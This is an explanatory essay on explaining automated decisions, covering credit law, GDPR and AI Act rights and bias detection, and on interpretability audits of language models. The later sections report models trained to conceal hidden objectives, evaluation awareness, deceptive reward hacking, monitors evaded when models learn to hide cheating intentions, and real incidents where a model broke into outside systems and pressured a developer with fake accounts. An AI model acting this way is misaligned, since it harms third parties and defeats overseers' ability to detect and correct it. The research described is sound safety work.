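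EU data protection law lets people correct inaccurate data about themselves. In 2017, however, Wachter and colleagues read the law as not requiring a company to specify which records had most influenced a decision, so a person might have to check tens of thousands of entries. Even one counterfactual narrows the search, but a model with a hundred inputs may have a huge number of them, and someone at the company still has to decide which few to send.

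Advice about the future also holds only if the lender keeps the same model. If the lender raises the pass mark from 0 to 1, an applicant who returns with an income of 35,000 still scores 0, and the lender refuses again. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could promise to approve the loan if the applicant meets the stated condition within a set time. This promise might help the applicant more than a better explanation would.

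How much an explanation helps someone contest a decision depends on how the decision is reviewed. If an official decides the case afresh and ignores the model, explaining how the model reached its output has no practical effect on the new decision. An explanation is more useful if the official reconsiders the model's output, or if the company corrects the data and runs the model again.

### What the law requires

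Lenders in the United States must give specific reasons when they refuse someone a loan, as *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) notes. Under Regulation B, which sets out this duty, a lender cannot simply state that the applicant's score was too low. An applicant whose notice listed "income" and "missed payment" would know which records to check, but not how much more they needed to earn, which a counterfactual explanation could give.

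For years it was less clear whether people in the EU had a right to an explanation of an individual decision. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no binding right of this kind, because only its non-binding preamble explicitly mentioned one. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that such a right exists for automated decisions.

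The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract. The phone company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that the customer's credit score was good. According to Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, a court ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had produced the score. Dun & Bradstreet gave only limited explanations, and the customer had to ask the Vienna authorities to enforce the order.

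*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its ruling, states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. It does not have to disclose its algorithm, as CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, an authority or court must weigh the two sides' interests. Under the judgment, a complicated formula is not an adequate explanation. The judgment suggests that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed.

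*Article 86* of the EU AI Act also lets people ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" when it makes a decision about them based on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, and other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, notes that the high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

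Article 86 took effect on 2 August 2026, but it probably has little practical force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that determine which of these systems count as high-risk. Systems already in use by then come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender that keeps its present model unchanged may therefore never have to give anyone an Article 86 explanation for it, though the 2025 ruling could still apply. The GDPR may also change, as proposed amendments were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

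There seems to be no good evidence that any of these notices leads to more successful challenges, even in the United States, where lenders have sent them for decades. A lender or regulator could test this by randomly varying what refused applicants receive and comparing how many successfully challenge the decision. Counting successful complaints alone would not be enough, because people with strong cases might have complained without a notice.

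The Austrian case shows how much effort it can take just to get an explanation. Few people would go through several rounds of proceedings over a contract worth 10 euros a month. The ruling was about the customer's right to an explanation, not whether the phone company should have refused her.

### Developers who write for patients

A notice that meets the law's requirements doesn't help someone who can't understand it. *Beyond SHAP and Anchors* (Abba Omar, Gilles and colleagues, 2025) tested how well developers write explanations for people outside their field. The participants were 124 graduate students on a course about building software with machine learning, most of whom had worked, interned or done research as data scientists. Each spent about eight hours writing explanations for an imaginary phone-based device that photographs the eye and grades diabetic damage on a scale of 0 to 4.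 They had to explain both the device in general and an individual result.

The researchers randomly gave each student one of six policies to follow. Half the policies were a single sentence calling for accessible, plain-language documentation. The others added a detailed list of requirements, including an eighth-grade reading level for untrained users. Some policies gave their purpose as preserving people's dignity, some as helping people work effectively with AI, and the rest gave no purpose.

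Nearly all the students (98%) included an image that highlighted parts of the eye, often without explaining how to read it. Although 45% wrote their individual explanations partly for patients, the researchers judged only about 2% of the solutions clear and accessible to people without technical knowledge. One of these compared the model to a helpful friend who sorts pictures. By contrast, another student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers.

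The detailed policies did not make the explanations clearer. They led more students to describe how to reduce the device's risks and how to report problems, but most students still left these out. Almost nobody named the organisation responsible for the device, although the first sentence of every policy required it. A patient who wanted to challenge a result would need to know whom to contact, and that would help them more than a highlighted picture of their retina.

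Thirty-one of the students claimed to have evidence that their language was plain enough, but the researchers agreed with only two of them. No student offered a readability score. Several thought it might be impossible to explain such a system simply, and one argued that engineers should spend their time on working systems rather than documentation.

Companies might do better, because their developers can consult doctors, designers and lawyers. The researchers judged the explanations themselves instead of testing them on patients, and they acknowledge that they may have been stricter than ordinary users. Some students compared their policies with one another, which could have hidden a difference between the groups. Even so, a gap this large suggests that legally requiring "clear and meaningful" explanations won't produce them unless someone checks whether the recipients understand them.

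Abba Omar and colleagues recommend that developers test explanations with the people who will receive them. They also report that end users who help design such systems usually don't ask for technical detail and would rather know that a model is in use, what data it uses, and whether an outside organisation has audited it.

### When people would give up accuracy for an explanation

Most people would like an explanation if it costs nothing. Van der Veer and colleagues wanted to know what people would choose if explanations made decisions less accurate. In February 2019 they held two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members of the public chosen to resemble the population. For five days the jurors listened to expert witnesses, asked them questions and discussed the issues. They then voted on which of three imaginary systems an organisation should use:

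- System A was less accurate than a human expert but could explain its decisions fully.
- System B was as accurate as an expert and could show which factors mattered, but not how.
- System C was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation.

The jurors considered four uses. The last row of the table shows how many thought it very or fairly important that the person affected receive an explanation.

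| | Diagnosing strokes | Matching donor kidneys | Recruiting staff | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose A (full explanation) | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Chose B (partial explanation) | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| Chose C (no explanation) | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |
| Explanation important | 10 | 13 | 24 | 26 |

Jurors mostly wanted an explanation when the person affected could act on it. A rejected job applicant could learn what to improve, and an offender could learn what to work on in rehabilitation. But a stroke patient needs the right treatment quickly, and jurors noted that doctors don't usually explain how they reached a diagnosis. Jurors also worried more about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice than in stroke diagnosis, and thought explanations would help people notice and challenge it. Some argued instead that an accurate system could correct the biases of human recruiters and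 police officers.

The two juries had only 36 members in total, and they disagreed about recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of 18 jurors chose System B, while the Manchester jurors split evenly among the three systems. The witnesses may also have influenced the results. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for stroke patients, but in the other two they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, not from job applicants or defendants. None of the cases concerned credit, although a refused borrower, like a rejected job applicant, wants to do better next time.

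The juries also had to assume that explanations reduce accuracy. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are sometimes just as accurate, as Rudin argues about tabular data. Where she is right, a recruiter could offer a full explanation without making worse decisions. Where explanations do reduce accuracy, the votes are evidence against a law that requires them for every decision, and van der Veer and colleagues recommend different rules for different fields. Professionals may not share the public's priorities. In a survey cited by van der Veer and colleagues, 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, though nobody had asked them to give up accuracy for it.

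### Finding discrimination

An explanation of one decision can be true and still hide discrimination, which many people hope explanations will reveal. Suppose the lender also subtracted 2 points from anyone who lived in a district where most residents belonged to an ethnic minority. An applicant there with an income of 30,000 and one missed payment would score −3. They could get the loan with an income of 45,000 (9 − 3 − 4 − 2 = 0) or with no missed payment (6 − 0 − 4 − 2 = 0). Moving house would not be enough, because their score would still be −1. An explanation that listed only the two changes that would be enough would be true, but it would not mention the district.

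Therefore, even a letter that listed every change that would have secured the loan on its own would not mention the district. Yet the same applicant would need only 35,000 if they lived in the other district. Someone would have to compare letters from both districts to discover this, which an individual applicant usually can't do.

Wachter and colleagues found a similar problem in a real dataset. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, and looked for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. For Black students, the changes included becoming white, which showed that the network used race. For white students, the changes did not include race, even though the same network made the predictions. A counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that race affected the decision,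 but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. They concluded that large-scale statistics are probably the best way to uncover systematic bias.

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm did not use race as an input. The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients with the same risk score. At the score where patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. If equally sick patients had received equal treatment, the share of Black patients among those selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

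The cause was that the developer had trained the algorithm to predict how much a patient's care would cost, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. An explanation of one Black patient's score would probably have pointed to low past spending on their care. That explanation would have been accurate and might have sounded reasonable, since low spending often means good health.

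Information about how the algorithm worked did help once the researchers had found the bias. Knowing that it predicted costs let them explain the bias, and they showed that predicting a combination of cost and health would greatly reduce it. But they found the bias by comparing scores with health records, which required data on thousands of patients, including their race.

People who judge a model's fairness from explanations tend to look at which features it uses. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) tested this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Participants read short biographies along with a model's recommendation and decided whether each person was a teacher or a professor. The explanations highlighted words about the job for some participants and words associated with gender for others.

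When the explanation highlighted gendered words, participants thought the model less fair and overruled it more often, whether its recommendation was right or wrong. This happened to correct some mistakes that matched gender stereotypes, such as labelling a female professor a teacher. When the highlighted words seemed relevant to the job, participants were more likely to let such mistakes stand. The explanations changed how fair the model seemed to participants but didn't help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

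These participants were judging other people's biographies. Someone whose own job was at stake might look harder, but they would have even less evidence because they would see only one decision. Features that look fair can also mislead. Wachter and colleagues cite an experiment in which models that mainly used features people considered fair were less accurate and slightly more racist. Whoever controls a model can also make its explanations look innocent.

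A regulator or researcher can compare outcomes across groups only with data on race or other sensitive characteristics, which companies may not hold or may hesitate to use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act now let companies that supply or use any AI system, not just high-risk ones, process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But the new provision does not require them to look for bias, so an applicant who is refused a loan and suspects discrimination still depends on the lender, a regulator or an outside researcher to compare outcomes.

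## Whether looking inside language models reveals harm before release

Hospitals were already using the patient-selection algorithm when Obermeyer and colleagues found its racial bias. Companies that make language models hope to find harmful behaviour before release. They already test models by giving them tasks and observing what they do. White-box methods, which examine a model's internals, are worth the extra effort only if they reveal something that good behavioural tests miss.

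### A hidden objective and four teams

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with a game. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used a version of the same model, describe its training. It was trained partly on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

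In one game, four teams tried to find a language model's hidden objective, which was to do whatever reward models would score highly. Chocolate in an omelette recipe was only a symptom of this objective. Three of the teams found the objective itself, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026). The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, whereas the others could also examine its internals and training data. The wider access probably helped, but we can't tell from the game how much of the help came from the internals.

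People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built an AI agent that could investigate the model repeatedly from the same starting point. It found the hidden objective in 13% of single runs, and often failed because it stuck to an early theory. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. If runs were independent, at least one of ten would succeed 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰), but someone who doesn't know the answer would still have to recognise the right report among the ten. The researchers had developed the agent on this game, so it might do worse on other models.

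Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both important to the agent's success. But the interpretability tool may itself have worked as a kind of search engine for that data, which a company can search directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same text as the model, and failed with one whose training text lacked the made-up documents.

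### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A test with only one hidden objective is narrow, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and trained each copy to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a particular country. They taught each behaviour through either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained every model not to admit the behaviour, using either a milder method or a harsher one that penalised confessions directly. Combining the two teaching methods with the two methods of discouraging confession gave four versions of each behaviour.

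In their March 2026 announcement, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the harsher training against confessions cut the confession rate on test prompts from about 51% to about 2% for models taught from documents. For models taught by example, the rate fell from about 9% to 1%.

The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target model in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. At the end of a run it named up to ten behaviours, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. Each set-up had 896 runs, 16 per model.

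| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User messages, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated behavioural tester | 30.9% |
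| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

These figures come from the paper. The March announcement gives about 37% for the basic agent.

The three best tools are all black-box methods that take the model out of its usual role as an assistant. They have it continue plain text, write the user's next message, or finish an answer that the agent has begun. These methods helped the agent when a second language model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results, but not when the agent had to think of the prompts itself.

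The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations) and steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. They helped mainly on the easiest targets, models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessions. On these models, the five white-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%, but text completion with a second model reached 86.6%. On models taught by example with the same milder training, the agent succeeded about 34% of the time with or without white-box tools. On models with the harsher training, white-box tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

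The black-box tools also did best on models taught from documents. On the hardest models, which were taught by example and harshly trained, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A company can't know which of these models its next one will resemble, so AuditBench's results give it little reason to rely on either approach alone.

White-box tools, which use a model's internals, made a large difference for some behaviours. In the March announcement, the agent with activation oracles found the opposition to AI regulation in 88% of runs on the easiest version, compared with 0% for the basic agent. The paper reports 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders and 1 of 16 for the basic agent. But with each of two black-box tools, the agent found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs, so it did not need the model's internals.

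In another case, some models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this behaviour, but a black-box tool did. The agent used it to have such a model write the user's messages, and the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations had contained such people. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different companies and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with milder training.

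*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a later study of the same collection, also found white-box and black-box methods about equally good. Both methods compare a fine-tuned model with its original. The white-box version subtracts one model's parameters from the other's and keeps only the strongest pattern in the difference. It worked much better than earlier methods on models taught from documents, but barely helped on models taught by example. The black-box version compares how likely each model is to write each possible next word and exaggerates the differences. It also worked without the original model.

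Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 game in which black-box methods also fell short, as they were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Their own scoring is generous because an agent could name nine behaviours the model did not have and still succeed. The results therefore provide little information about false alarms, each of which a company would have to investigate. The researchers also planted every behaviour through brief extra training, which tends to leave a small, readable trace in the activations, so harmful behaviour that develops gradually may be harder to find.

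### Why accurate tools failed to help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent by checking whether its output contained enough information to identify the planted behaviour. Several tools that passed this check did not help the agent find the behaviour.

The agent never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could write the beginning of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing.

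Other tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misconduct they had not engaged in, and the agent spent its time investigating these false confessions. When the agent had Petri's reports, it questioned the target model only about a third as often. In half of these runs, it tested ideas taken from the reports, such as a desire for self-preservation, which was not one of the planted behaviours. The reports did help with some behaviours. The agent recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with them, compared with 17 without.

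The agent could also draw the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A person or a more capable agent might have followed up the clue. AuditBench therefore measures how useful these tools were to one fairly weak investigator, and their ranking could change with a better one.

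### Finding the root cause with natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success with natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words. They returned to the model with the hidden objective and had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate it. They trained both the natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text that did not include the made-up documents. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could find the root cause even without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, whether or not the agents had the training data.

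In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read descriptions of the model's activations, some of which described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting the chocolate to the other biases.

This does not contradict AuditBench, because the agent there had to find out what a model did, while in the May test it had to find out why. A report in the May test counted as successful only if it established that the model knew about the biases of reward models. The agents also had to list the odd behaviours they found, which was the task closest to AuditBench's. The natural language autoencoder did not significantly increase the number they listed, so it helped little there too.

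The May test also covered just one model, which learned about the biases from documents, and AuditBench found that models taught this way are the easiest to audit. The results also depended on the layer, since a natural language autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An investigator who doesn't know the answer would have no obvious way to choose the right layer. The grading may also have favoured white-box tools, because the researchers added a rule that gave more credit to evidence from a model's internals. They added it because the earlier rules had undervalued such evidence, and they checked the new rules against their own judgement of 22 reports.

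A simple search was sometimes enough. When the agent could search only the text from the first stage of training, it tried "reward model" or a similar term and found the made-up documents almost immediately, so the natural language autoencoder was almost a distraction. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they assumed the cause lay in the later stages and looked mostly there. The autoencoder improved their results. The autoencoder is probably most useful to a company that has the data but doesn't know what to search for, or to an outside auditor who has the model but not the data.

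### Causes that a transcript already reveals

Researchers planted all of these behaviours, but *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested white-box tools on behaviours that had arisen on their own. A program collected 30 responses to each of many prompts and looked for anything unexpected, such as a coding mistake. An agent then suggested causes and tested each by editing the prompt. For example, if confusing parameter names had caused the mistake, renaming them should make it rarer.

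The researchers then showed another agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, the transcript of one response and a proposed edit, and asked it how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of the tools made the predictions more accurate than those based on the transcript alone. This held for two target models and three families of predicting models, despite many attempts to get the agents to use the tools better.

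The tools' output usually mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never stated that one had led to the other. Sometimes a tool helped, as with the coding mistake, where the natural language autoencoder's description showed that the model had misunderstood the parameters. But in other cases the output misled the agent, and the gains and losses cancelled out.

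Karvonen and colleagues apply this result to Anthropic's system cards, the reports the company publishes about its models. Anthropic might write in a card that a model represented a way around its permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it represented the workaround as forbidden, and a description of its activations can't establish that. The researchers recommend treating such claims as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. They also point out that most case studies in the cards don't report what a reader could have learned from the transcript alone, so it's unclear how much the white-box tools added.

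The behaviours in this study were mostly simple, and the tools might do better on elaborate ones, such as code written to fool a grader. Karvonen and colleagues still value the tools because they give evidence about internal states that no other method can provide. But the researchers are not encouraged by the tools' failure on simple cases, where anyone could check the answer.

### Suspicion of a test that a model does not voice

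Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model sometimes writes that it suspects a test, but it may also recognise one without mentioning it. White-box methods could add the most in the second case.

One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer. Anthropic puts the model in an invented company, where it learns that the engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. But a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

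Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested in 16 of Anthropic's tests, seven of alignment and nine of ability. They picked 50 random tokens from each transcript, had the natural language autoencoder describe the activation at each one, and counted the transcript as aware if any description referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of the 16 tests. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced suspicion. It voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail test.

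For comparison, the method flagged two (4%) of 50 transcripts from people at Anthropic who were using the model for programming. Both were conversations about designing tests.

Two experiments also suggest that the measure tracks something real. As expected, it rose when the researchers added to the model's activations a direction that represents being tested, and fell when they subtracted it. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more like ordinary requests, the measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

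The measure can't show how strongly a model suspects it is being tested, or how often. A transcript counts as aware if even one of its 50 descriptions is flagged, so the rate is very sensitive to mistakes. If the method wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would be miscounted as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The measure can also be too low. On the blackmail test it was lower than the rate of voiced suspicion, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the short passage in which the model mentioned the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using it only to compare tests or conditions.

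Some of this awareness may also be harmless. On ability tests, the descriptions sometimes included the benchmark's name, but the model may only have recognised a familiar type of exam question, which would give it no obvious reason to answer differently.

A simpler method would be to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not compare this method with their white-box measure. They argue that a follow-up question could lead the model to notice clues it had missed the first time, and that a deceptive model might not answer honestly. Both objections are reasonable, but without the comparison we don't know how much the white-box measure adds.

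### Newer models and the effect on behaviour

Later models seem to suspect tests more often, although Anthropic has changed how it measures this. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. For later models, an agent with white-box tools reviews each transcript, and another model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness seems to have shaped a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

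cheema objects that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might refuse a harmful request it would otherwise have accepted, or it might take a risk because it assumes nothing is real. These possibilities have opposite implications for safety, and the 43% figure doesn't distinguish between them. An experiment could, as when Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested and it misbehaved more often.

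A black-box experiment can also measure part of the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat and added a sentence stating that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also shows only what happens when a model is told about the test. To learn how a model behaves when it infers that it is being tested, researchers need a way to detect or suppress that suspicion, and white-box methods are well suited to this.

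### What turned up the serious incidents

Behavioural tests and searches of transcripts uncovered the most alarming behaviour of 2026. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on a hacking exercise it had given to Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had real internet access. In 9 of 43 runs it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

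Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum. Training may have improved, or the models may have recognised that they were being tested. More behavioural tests of the same kind could not easily settle this, because both explanations predict good results.

Anthropic found other incidents in its own records. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and identified three cases in which a model had broken into real outside systems. In August, staff discovered that the search had left out some transcripts, and they found a fourth case, from January 2026, among those. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

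Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders when it audited Opus 4.6 before release, yet it did not identify that model's incident until August. The tool might still have revealed the incident if applied to the right transcript. But somebody has to choose which transcripts to examine, and the tool becomes impractical on passages longer than about ten thousand tokens. The scan for web addresses takes little compute and could cover hundreds of millions of transcripts. A company could use such a scan to find suspicious cases, then use white-box tools to work out why they happened.

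Opus 4.6's audit is a small example of this order. Automated behavioural tests showed that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output. In one case, the researchers had rigged a calculator to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The natural language autoencoder's output suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and relied on that. The output mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate white-box method confirmed that the model had calculated its answer in advance.

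White-box analysis is now a regular part of Anthropic's audits. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, includes large-scale monitoring of activations during training. But it was the incidents that made the company less certain about safety, so in its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

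METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed that report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

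### Signals that may come before bad behaviour

White-box methods would be especially useful if something changed inside a model before its behaviour did. Researchers at OpenAI looked for such a signal in 2025. They had trained GPT-4o to give bad answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, and it began to misbehave on unrelated questions too. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after this training, and found features that seemed to represent kinds of character, or "personas". One of these features was most active on text in the voice of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained model behave better.

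The researchers also mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions. With a small share of bad examples, this feature could become more active while their standard test for misalignment still found nothing. Supporters hope for this kind of early warning, although a larger or more varied behavioural test might also have detected the change. The researchers also knew that the training data was bad and found the feature by studying models that already misbehaved.

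Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, start with a trait that the researchers name, such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. They prompt a model to show the trait in some answers and avoid it in others, then calculate:

persona vector = average activation in answers with the trait − average activation in answers without it

Once researchers have found a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, they can measure how far a new activation points in that direction. Measuring this at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything, lets them predict how strongly the trait will appear in the response. They can also apply the measure to training examples to identify, before training, those likely to strengthen the trait.

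The predictions were best at separating prompts that openly encouraged the trait from prompts that discouraged it, which a person could do by reading them. They were weaker among prompts of the same kind. The experiments also used small open models. A persona vector can track only a trait that somebody has already named, so it is better suited to monitoring known dangers than to finding new ones.

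### Written reasoning as a cheaper warning

Investigators can read a model's written reasoning without access to its activations, as they did after the attack on Hugging Face.

A model's reasoning can also help a monitor catch misconduct as it happens. In 2025, OpenAI researchers had one language model watch another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of systematic cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the monitored model during training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. A company that trains directly against bad reasoning may therefore make misconduct harder to detect without stopping it.

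Models also leave causes out of their written reasoning without any such training. Anthropic researchers measured this in 2025 by adding hints to questions, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If a model changed its answer to B only when the hint was present, the hint had probably caused the change, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates could be different for current ones. The hints also took little thought to use, whereas a model may have to write down more of its reasoning when a harmful task takes many steps.

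Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a similar omission in Opus 4.6. They asked the model for a random odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions of its activations did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions and used the difference to alter the activations, the model gave odd numbers more often. This is good evidence that the reward influenced the answer, but removing the formula had already shown this, because the model then always gave an odd number. The effect of altering the activations was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

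In a more realistic case, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a programming task without using macros, shortcuts that run a series of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it had not. Its written output did not explain why. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions presented the line as a way to mislead a grader. Anyone who read the script closely could have spotted the false line, but the descriptions gave a reason to think it was more than a careless mistake.

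Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. A false line in a script leaves evidence in the output, but advice that a model deliberately makes worse may look like an honest mistake, and innocent-looking reasoning could make a monitor more likely to accept it.

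Karvonen and colleagues tried to make models better at reporting what influences them. They trained two Qwen models on thousands of prompt-editing experiments, teaching each to predict whether an edit would change its own behaviour. The training included no questions with hints, yet both models became much better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer. An investigator can check such a prediction by removing the hint and asking again.
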